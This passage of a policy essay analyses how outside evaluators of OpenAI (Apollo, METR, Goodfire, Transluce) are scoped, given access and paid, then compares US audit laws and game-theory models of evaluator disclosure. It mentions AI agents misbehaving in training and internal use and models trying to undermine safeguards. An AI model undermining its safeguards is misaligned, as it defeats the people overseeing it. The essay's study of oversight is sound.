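| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses |
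| Redaction | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |

*"Not reported" means that neither the US public radio network NPR nor ITPro gives the term.*

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold data because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold data to avoid looking bad. A record that makes OpenAI look bad may also contain a trade secret, and OpenAI decides which reason applies. Apollo can tell readers which questions it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers still won't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

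METR has more freedom to choose what to look for. It sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to try within the one training run that OpenAI has agreed to open up. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment, which involved a broad survey of misbehaviour.

Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Zvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer would show that Goodfire values its independence, but it may still hope to keep OpenAI as a customer.

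### How many monitors each question has

Although OpenAI will have four evaluators, few questions will have more than one.

| Question | Who will examine it |
|---|---|
| Does training encourage models to undermine their safeguards? | Apollo |
| How did models misbehave in the largest reinforcement learning run? | METR, and Goodfire if it studies the same run |
| Are OpenAI's own alignment tests good enough? | Transluce |
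| Have models tried to undermine safeguards while in use inside OpenAI? | Apollo |
| Would OpenAI's monitoring detect misbehaviour? | Apollo in part, and METR if it and OpenAI agree on a scope |
| How do test results affect decisions to release a model? | Nobody in 2026; Transluce in early 2027 |
| Does OpenAI follow its own safety commitments? | Nobody |

*Based on the terms OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce announced.*

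The evaluators divide the work between them, like guards who each watch part of a boundary, so they have few chances to leave work to each other. But if Transluce misses a flaw in OpenAI's alignment tests, probably nobody else will catch it.

The most promising overlap is between Apollo and METR. Apollo will look only for attempts to subvert safeguards, but across several stages of a model's development, while METR will look for any kind of misbehaviour in one training run. If Apollo can also see that run, each may notice things the other overlooks, because they are searching in different ways. If it cannot, they are inspecting different conduct and neither can catch what the other misses.

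OpenAI's earlier engagement with METR and Redwood was a better example of two monitors studying one question, because each sent a researcher to examine the same monitoring system. But they published a joint summary, so outsiders can't tell how much the second researcher added.

### Questions that nobody was assigned

The most important gap, as Zvi points out, is that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers checking this an embedded evaluator's primary job. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mostly examine models and their tests, so an evaluator could find that a test works well without learning whether managers ignored its result. Transluce's planned work in 2027 comes closest to covering this, because it should include information on how results affect decisions to release models.

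The August investigation left open whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern, and the November agreements don't clearly assign that question to anyone. California's attorney general alleged in a November lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use, so it may come across some of these incidents. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but OpenAI gave it a training run to study instead.

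According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident should establish what happened, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry can give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was narrower, and nobody has a published assignment to complete the full investigation.

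OpenAI can reasonably answer that this is a first phase. It says it will keep working with several independent organisations, some of which study models that are already public or close to release. Four evaluators can't examine everything at once, and starting with training and internal use makes sense after agents misbehaved there. But OpenAI also agreed to each evaluator's scope before the work began. If the company is reluctant to expose something, hiring a fifth evaluator on the same terms won't necessarily reveal it.

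### Whether the access matches the pledge

OpenAI's critics object more to the conditions evaluators work under than to the choice of evaluators. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the evaluations' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. She considers these interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. She also says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

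Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve each member of an evaluator's team, and that OpenAI has given the four evaluators very different amounts of time and access. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism. For example, OpenAI must approve the staff whom Apollo can interview, and Transluce has six weeks.

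In October METR said that evaluators experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the code OpenAI uses for training. The November agreements give some evaluators some of this material, but only what OpenAI has selected for each assessment.

OpenAI responds that standards for embedded evaluations do not yet exist. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators and help establish best practices. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside evaluators, says OpenAI is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

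The four agreements differ because there is no industry standard, but that doesn't explain why they fall short of Altman's pledge. "Employee-like access" is vague, since employees don't all see the same things, yet most can message a colleague without asking permission. On the other hand, Apollo's six people will have four months, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days. Zvi seems right that the programme is worthwhile and the partners are credible, but that it doesn't meet the pledge. The first reports won't show whether the agreements will lead to wider access, as Apollo hopes, or replace it.

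### Three dismissals

By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had fired three safety employees who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to Zvi, the ostensible reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, but the former employees have drawn attention to OpenAI's treatment of evaluators. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. All three say the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it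 wants to.

Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right that the rule keeps evaluators from learning what they need. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was justified without knowing what information the three employees shared. People who have just lost their jobs may also judge their former employer more harshly, though these three knew more than most critics about how it had dealt with investigators.

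The dismissals could make monitoring harder even if they were fair. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders has reason to say as little as possible to an evaluator. Zvi calls this a potential chilling effect. Having more evaluators on site wouldn't make it any safer for such an employee to talk to them.

### People and money

The teams involved are small. Three investigators spent six days on the Hugging Face attack, or 18 working days if all three were there throughout. Apollo's team of six could put in about 500 working days over four months. METR and Redwood, both small organisations, also had to staff two assignments at OpenAI at once from 29 July to 11 August.

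METR (2025) asked for donations in its November 2025 progress report, saying that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Analysing the Hugging Face records used $400,000 of credits in six days. At that rate, $5 million would pay for 75 days of computing, with nothing left for staff. Without OpenAI's free credits, METR would have had to spend 8 per cent of a year's budget for one area on the six-day analysis, or examine far fewer records.

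Refusing payment protects METR from the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, but donors then have to cover its costs, and each donor, like the households of Kumaon, can hope that others will pay. METR still depends on OpenAI for the records and, in a large investigation, for the computing power to read them.

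## Laws and proposals on who appoints and pays AI auditors

In 2028, Illinois will become the first US state to require AI developers to hire outside auditors, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

Other schemes are voluntary or unfinished. On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither obliges a developer to hire one. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes. The FRONTIER Act, which would make audits compulsory for the largest developers nationwide, was still before Congress in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The European Union's Code of Practice for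 general-purpose AI sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) mention in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors required | One a year for each large developer | None | One for each company | One for each of the largest developers |
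| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The company | Not reported |
| Who pays | The developer, unless the auditor works for free | The developer may pay | Not reported | Not reported |
| Guaranteed access | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | None | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which sends officials a redacted copy | The developer | A committee of the company's board | Not reported |

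*"Not reported" means that neither Business Standard nor CBS News gives the term.*

### Illinois: checking whether developers keep their promises

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It must also follow the framework and hire a third party every year to check that it has.

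This would fill the largest gap in OpenAI's November agreements, none of which covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Those commitments would have one monitor instead of none. The auditor must report any material deviation from the Act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover, but the developer decides what to promise on each, so a developer that promises little can pass the audit without being especially careful.

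The developer also chooses the auditor. The Act forbids either of them from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose the client the following year. Suppose an auditor normally has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a client each year, so that each renewal leads to ten years of work on average. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 per cent, the auditor loses an average of 0.4 × 10, or four years' profit from that client. Fixed prices did not make New York's garages strict either. A French company has to keep its auditors for six years, whereas a developer in Illinois can change auditor every year.

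The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the Act would exclude Anthropic's evaluator Faculty if Faculty's owner, Accenture, earned consulting fees from systems built on Anthropic's models.

The Illinois Act gives auditors stronger access than OpenAI's evaluators have now. Auditors gain a legal right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes under the Act. But developers may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on the premises. The audit provisions don't specify who settles disputes over what is necessary. They also mention materials but not interviews with staff, without which an auditor may not know which documents to ask for.

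The developer receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. If officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version.

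The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards, so an investigator might later discover an improper redaction. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework. These rules may deter a developer from hiding a serious failure, but officials would still first learn about the failure from a document the developer had edited.

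### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for ending that recognition, for example over a conflict of interest or a misrepresentation in an audit report. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these auditors to accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess. As in Illinois, the payment must not depend on the result.

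The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer may still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, where having had an audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. Because the benefit comes from having had an audit, a developer may prefer the recognised auditor who is easiest to work with. The other side could try to use an unfavourable finding against the developer.

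Recognised auditors will report to the agency and the state legislature every year on matters such as their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found at any developer.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of the bill, which would have set up a state commission on AI standards and safety. The enacted law gives the task to an existing agency instead. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so some people whose employers may be audited will help shape the standards for auditors.

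The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The conflict-of-interest rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are broader than those in Illinois. They cover any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. A consulting company that relies on a developer's models would therefore find it harder to audit that developer in California than in Illinois. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, which could prevent Goodfire from auditing the safeguards for a training run if it had helped build them.

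The California legislature weakened one of these rules before passing the bill. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so someone who hopes to join the developer soon afterward has a reason to be lenient. The law is stricter about people moving the other way, since former employees must wait 12 months before auditing work for which they had material responsibility.

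Under AB 1405, the auditor must tell the client about anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess, and about material gaps in the information or access it had. The bill does not guarantee that anyone else will find out, whereas Apollo can tell the public similar things about its work at OpenAI.

The registry could raise or lower the number of competing auditors. It excludes anyone who doesn't register, but the fee can't exceed the cost of running the scheme, and applicants mainly have to describe their services and procedures. A public list would also make it easier for a developer to find a replacement for an auditor it dislikes.

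Under California's law, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry. Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, but auditors there still invented readings. California's agency may investigate a complaint, but the law doesn't require it to recheck a sample of audits when nobody has complained.

### One auditor under the accord

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to monitor their models, have both an internal team and an outsider check that the monitoring works, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the monitoring and the checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard points out that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

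Under the White House AI accord, each company needs only "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). OpenAI has gone further by bringing in four, although none of them covers all of its controls.

The auditor reports to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. This could help if managers had kept a problem from the directors. But the directors also have to protect the company's interests, and they may be reluctant to act on a finding that would delay a profitable model. The clauses that The Western Journal quotes don't require the directors to publish anything.

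### A licence to compete

Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill's requirements would depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News reports that an independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. OpenAI supports compulsory audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

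An auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer did what it promised, whereas a federal auditor would also have to judge whether the promises were good enough. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass the Illinois audit but fail the federal one. The federal auditor would also have more room to be lenient, because there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk and an outsider would find it hard to show that a generous judgement was wrong.

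The bill would have the government license competing verification organisations and let it revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable in practice, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for this approach. Fathom expects competition to improve testing methods, which change too fast for lawmakers to write into a statute.

Competition could also make verifiers more lenient if developers choose among them, as the phrase "competitive marketplace" in Fathom's announcement suggests they would. Suppose a verifier has five equally valuable clients, and a strict report gives one of them an even chance of leaving. The verifier then loses a tenth of its business on average by being strict. It would lose all of its business along with its licence, so it is better off being strict if leniency would raise the chance of losing the licence by more than 10 percentage points.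 If more verifiers enter the market and each has only two clients, a strict report loses the verifier a quarter of its business on average, and the threshold rises to 25 points. The threat of losing a licence therefore deters leniency less as rivals are added, for much the same reason that Becker and Milbourn thought competition made a rating agency's reputation less valuable.

Catastrophes are also rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anything exposed its mistakes. The government would need another way to test verifiers' work, such as repeating part of it. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records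 made as events happen. Such records would help any auditor, since one who arrives after an incident depends on what the developer happened to keep.

The Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, provided that law also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The developer would then have one auditor, chosen under federal rules, so a federal law might not add a second.

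### How deep an audit goes

None of these schemes grades how thorough an audit must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions.

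Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, which would give auditors more access to non-public information and make them rely less on the company's statements. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer.

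The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were far from that level, because they could check OpenAI's records only against other records from OpenAI. Adding auditors who also rely on the company's records doesn't raise the level of assurance, though it may catch mistakes in how the first auditor read them.

More than 40 people contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, including staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations now evaluating OpenAI. These staff know the work better than most people, but their organisations could gain from greater demand for audits. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it and aren't speaking for their employers.

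To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait for a period before moving from a developer to an auditor, or the reverse. California has adopted a waiting period in only one direction. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor insists on the same access and the same right to publish, a developer can't find one that asks for less, though it could still look for one that judges the evidence more leniently.

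Standard terms matter even more because Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. They also suggest that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality. This comes closer to Gujarat's back-checks than anything in the California laws, because somebody would examine auditors' work without waiting for a complaint.

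On payment they are less definite. They say that researchers should urgently explore alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessment as a complement to a company's own safety work. It says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This leaves each developer to decide when and how deeply its models are assessed. The developer knows its models best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

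The Forum distinguishes three reasons for using outsiders, each of which affects the number of monitors differently. One is to confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, as in Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests. This adds a monitor, but one who may miss the same problems as the developer. The Forum acknowledges that reviewing only a test's design can't reveal errors in how the developer carried it out.

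An assessor may instead use its own methods, as METR will when it chooses which experiments to try on OpenAI's training run. It is then more likely to notice something the developer missed. The third reason is to supply expertise or extra staff for the developer's own assessments, which is close to Goodfire's role. This help may make a model safer, but it adds to the developer's team and doesn't give outsiders another monitor.

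The Forum also says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This shortage limits how many monitors a developer can have, but it could protect a strict auditor once audits become compulsory. A developer in Illinois that must hire an auditor every year will find it harder to dismiss one if it has only three others to choose from.

### Paying through a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers should not choose their own auditors. Their model is an association that more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The members shared the cost of inspecting and insuring boilers, and the association grew into the first TÜV, one of the organisations that now inspect German cars.

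Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI developers pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, who would have to switch to assessing another developer after a set period. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. They seem to have calculated this from companies' total capital spending, so the actual contributions could be lower. Even $10 million would be twice what METR said each of its main areas of work could use in 2026.

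Assessors would then compete for the fund's approval instead of a developer's, so their number could grow without making it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. The fund could also pay two assessors to examine the same question, which a developer might not do because of the cost. In these respects it resembles the central pool in Gujarat. Assessors would still need the developer's permission to see its models and records. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access and a protected way to report interference, and that companies should face sanctions for retaliating. They don't explain who could impose those sanctions.

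A company that contributed a large share of the money might still influence the fund. If one developer paid $50 million of the fund's $150 million, the nonprofit would have reason to hesitate before approving an assessor whom that developer opposed. The Kumaon guards had less to fear from any single household because each household paid only a small part of their wages.

It is also unclear why a developer would pay into the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, and that insurers could later offer lower premiums to companies with credible assessments. They admit that such insurance will be hard to arrange because AI's risks are so widespread. In Kumaon, a household that refused to pay for the guard risked losing its firewood. A developer that refused to pay would only go without an assessment, which it might not want anyway, unless a law or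 an insurer required one.

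## How dependence on the developer changes the effect of numbers

Even if a common fund paid AI evaluators, they would still depend on developers for access, whereas a forest guard can simply walk into the forest. The volunteer's dilemma can include this dependence by treating the risk of losing access as the downside of publishing. Nobody seems to have measured that risk for AI evaluators, so the reporting games below use invented numbers, and their results show only what follows from the assumptions.

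### When publishing can cost an evaluator its access

Suppose that several evaluators know the same damaging fact about a developer. They all want the public to know, so each gains b = 10 if any of them publishes it. Access is worth A = 20 to an evaluator, and whoever publishes loses it with probability q, so the expected loss from publishing is q × A.

If q is 0.1, the expected loss from publishing is 2, so a sole evaluator publishes. If five evaluators know the fact and face the same risk, each can hope that another will publish. When all five behave alike, the chance that nobody publishes is (q × A/b)^(n/(n−1)), which is 0.2^1.25, or 13 per cent.

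A developer with five evaluators may also find it easier to drop one, because it can still say that outsiders check its work. If this raises q to 0.4, an evaluator who publishes loses 8 on average, and the chance that nobody publishes is 76 per cent, although a sole evaluator facing the same risk would still publish.

However, one reason to have several evaluators is that one may find what another misses. Suppose each has only an even chance of finding the fact, independently of the others.

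| Risk of losing access (q) | One evaluator who knows the fact | One evaluator with an even chance of discovering it | Five evaluators, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Chance that the public learns the fact, in an invented example with b = 10 and A = 20.*

The last column is the same in both cases because an evaluator who can't be sure that the others know the fact is more willing to publish it. With these numbers, that extra willingness exactly makes up for the evaluators who never discover the fact. If q is below about 0.29, five evaluators do better than one who might miss the fact. Above 0.5, an evaluator loses more by publishing than it gains, so none publishes, whether there is one evaluator or several.

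A lone evaluator may therefore stay silent too. Buck, who works at Redwood Research, posted notes about third-party assessment on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter compared evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. The commenter said the firm kept quiet about fraud because Enron was too big a client to lose.

In reply, Buck said that Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and that losing them would not threaten its existence. Suppose that one of the five evaluators values access at 5 instead of 20. Its average loss from publishing is then only 2 when q is 0.4. If the others know this, they can leave publication to that evaluator, just as guards can leave patrols to whoever minds them least. Adding one evaluator that can do without its access may do more for publication than adding four that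 can't. But an evaluator that works without official access may also have seen less, which would leave it with less to publish.

### Whether other evaluators protect the one who publishes

The risk of losing access could also fall as evaluators are added, because if a developer drops one of five, the other four can tell the public. Suppose a sole evaluator faces a 0.6 risk of losing access and stays silent, while the threat of publicity lowers the risk to 0.1 for each of five evaluators. The chance that at least one publishes a fact they all know then rises from zero to 87 per cent. In this game, adding evaluators helps mainly if it makes each one harder to drop, and harms mainly if it makes each one easier to replace.

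Short contracts make it easier to drop an evaluator without anyone noticing. OpenAI, for example, could drop Apollo or Transluce simply by not arranging another project. Brundage and colleagues say that developers typically grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Other evaluators might therefore be unable to tell whether an evaluator was punished or its project had just ended. It would be easier to tell if developers had to publish their reasons for ending or not renewing each arrangement.

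Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, give another reason why having more monitors can protect against capture. In their model, a government bribes news outlets to hide evidence of its failings. An outlet that breaks the story alone gains the whole audience, worth a, so each outlet stays silent only if it receives at least a. Silencing n outlets therefore costs the government n × τ × a, where τ measures how hard it is to transfer money to them. If staying in power is worth r, silencing every outlet costs more than it is worth once n exceeds r/(τ × a). For example, if r is 100, a is 20 and τ is 1, the government would pay 80 to silence four outlets, but not 120 to silence six.

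An AI evaluator that would attract donations or prestige by revealing a serious problem resembles one of the media outlets in Besley and Prat's model, because it gains more when the others keep quiet. But a bribe costs money each time it works, while a developer that threatens to withdraw access loses nothing unless somebody publishes, so it could threaten twenty evaluators as easily as two. Besley and Prat mention rationing access to future news as a subtler method than bribery. In another version of their model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigating, and the government captures only the high-quality ones. A developer might likewise worry only about the few evaluators with enough access to find something serious.

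Evaluators might also be safer if they published together. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) studies people who would publicly sign a controversial statement if enough others did. They sign in private, and an administrator publishes the names if the number of signatures reaches a set threshold; otherwise, nobody learns who signed.

Suppose that an evaluator who publishes a finding alone has a 90 per cent chance of losing access, which it values at 20, but that each of five who publish together has only a 10 per cent chance. Each evaluator gains 10 if anyone publishes the finding, and another 5 if its own name is on it. An evaluator who publishes alone gains 15 but has an expected loss of 18, so nobody wants to go first. Joining the other four adds a gain of 5 and an expected loss of 2, so each would join if it were sure of the rest. A joint statement that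 stays sealed until all five have signed would let them publish together without anyone taking the larger risk.

Without the extra 5, the arrangement fails because each evaluator would rather let the other four publish and get the shared benefit without the loss of 2. Cashman notes that the model doesn't apply where a single report is enough, because other people's reports can then discourage someone from reporting. So safety in numbers only encourages evaluators to publish if each additional name adds some benefit, perhaps because officials ignore uncorroborated claims.

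Cashman says that whether a larger group is safer is an empirical question. An opponent may be able to punish each extra signatory just as easily, or may punish a large group more harshly. But a developer that dropped all five of its evaluators at once would at least have to explain why it had none left. Confidentiality clauses could still prevent evaluators from signing, whatever the threshold.

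### Why a second evaluator may not confirm a finding

Demanding corroboration also has drawbacks. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models someone who has several opportunities to commit an offence, each seen by a different witness. Witnesses who make accusations risk retaliation, which is more likely if the accused goes free. The judge convicts if the accused is likely enough to have committed at least one offence, no matter which.

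When there are two witnesses and the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if both accuse the offender. The offender therefore commits at most one offence. A witness who sees it can infer that the other saw nothing and may not back up an accusation, and so has reason to keep quiet. With more witnesses, each becomes more likely to accuse, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where each becomes less likely to act. Yet the judge learns less from the accusations as a whole, and offences become more common. If the judge considers each offence separately, accusations become highly informative.

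OpenAI's evaluators have mostly separate assignments, so each may be the only outside witness to what it finds. If officials acted only when several evaluators complained, an evaluator with a single serious finding would have reason not to report it. Officials would do better to judge each finding on its own evidence.

Pei and Strulovici study testimony that a judge can't check, whereas an evaluator may have transcripts to support its claims. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) points out that OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence from Apollo becomes public. Readers who see only the conclusion have to take Apollo's word for it, much as a judge has to take a witness's.

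An evaluator may also have a selfish reason not to confirm someone else's finding. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models reporting in Britain's National Health Service. Colleagues who support a whistleblower's account expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may stay silent even when they believe the report. Job protection doesn't remove this fear. An AI evaluator that had approved a safeguard would have a similar reason not to confirm a flaw that another evaluator later found, because doing so would mean admitting that it had missed the flaw.

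Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues and compulsory publication of outcomes for each named hospital organisation. For AI evaluators, the equivalent of the amnesty might be a right to correct an earlier report without losing pay or accreditation. Support for these ideas is mostly theoretical, since the NHS analysis is a three-player game-theory model and the comparison with AI is only an analogy.

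### Making every evaluator report

When one evaluator publishes, it can embarrass another that knew the same thing and said nothing. Suppose that in the first game, with five evaluators and a 10 per cent risk of losing access, a silent evaluator loses 1 in reputation if another publishes and it becomes clear that both knew. The chance that nobody publishes then falls from 13 to 6 per cent. If the loss is more than 2, every evaluator publishes, because staying silent harms it more than risking its access.

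This pressure depends on outsiders knowing what each evaluator saw. If evaluators have separate assignments, one that stays silent can plausibly claim it never saw the evidence.

A duty to file separate reports would remove the waiting game. Each evaluator would have to state what it found on a given question by the same date, without seeing the others' reports. In the example, all five would publish and each could expect 10 − 2 = 8, the same as in the waiting game. The duty would therefore guarantee that the fact comes out without leaving evaluators worse off on average. If the developer can't easily replace all five at once, the risk falls and they gain from the duty.

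The reports would have to reach someone other than the developer, and someone would have to punish evaluators for leaving out findings. A duty to report findings also gives evaluators a reason not to look for any. Instead of withholding findings, they could then free-ride by inspecting less, which is harder to spot.

Comparing reports with each other can discourage careless or dishonest ones. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes this for skills, which are add-ons for language models. Several auditors each vote on whether a skill is malicious, and those on the losing side pay a penalty. Truthful voting is the only stable strategy if most auditors are honest.

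The proposal's simulation has 15 honest auditors and five malicious ones, and draws five for each round. If every vote counted equally, malicious auditors would form a majority in about 7 per cent of rounds. With ten of each, they would form one in half the rounds. The proposal gives more weight to auditors with better reputations, which should help. But evaluators who all depend on the same developer are under the same pressure, so most of them could soften their reports, and a penalty for disagreeing with the majority would then fall on the honest ones. Rechecking a sample of the work, as in Gujarat, avoids this problem because it compares reports with the facts.

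### What auditors gain by looking hard

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) examines how a government should pay AI auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. In its model, high-quality auditors detect unsafe behaviour 60 per cent of the time, while low-quality auditors never detect it. A high-quality auditor earns 1 unit less than a low-quality one because of its extra costs. Companies can see an auditor's quality before they decide how safely to behave.

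A bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught fails to keep auditors vigilant. A company that sees a high-quality auditor coming will behave safely, so the auditor finds nothing, collects no bounty and ends up with a payoff of −1, while a low-quality auditor gets zero. Auditors therefore stop investing in quality, and companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back from any that let unsafe behaviour through. When companies adjust to the auditor, a high-quality auditor keeps the payment and gains 0.2, while a low-quality one loses it and gets zero. The rule works less well when companies ignore the auditor and always act unsafely, because even good auditors then miss many problems and 1.2 is too little to make investing in quality worthwhile. The government also has to learn about incidents from a source other than the auditors.

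The model had 50 auditors, and reducing them to ten didn't change the results. But each company still dealt with a single auditor, so this is little evidence about the effect of hosting five evaluators instead of one. The model's auditors also didn't risk losing access by reporting a problem. Where evaluators do face that risk, a funder could counteract it by taking back payments from those that stay silent. In the reporting game, when the risk is 10 per cent, all five evaluators would publish if the funder reclaimed more than 2 from each one that knew the fact and kept quiet. At a risk of 40 per cent, it would have to reclaim more than 8. A developer has no reason to enforce such a rule against itself, so somebody else would have to provide the money.

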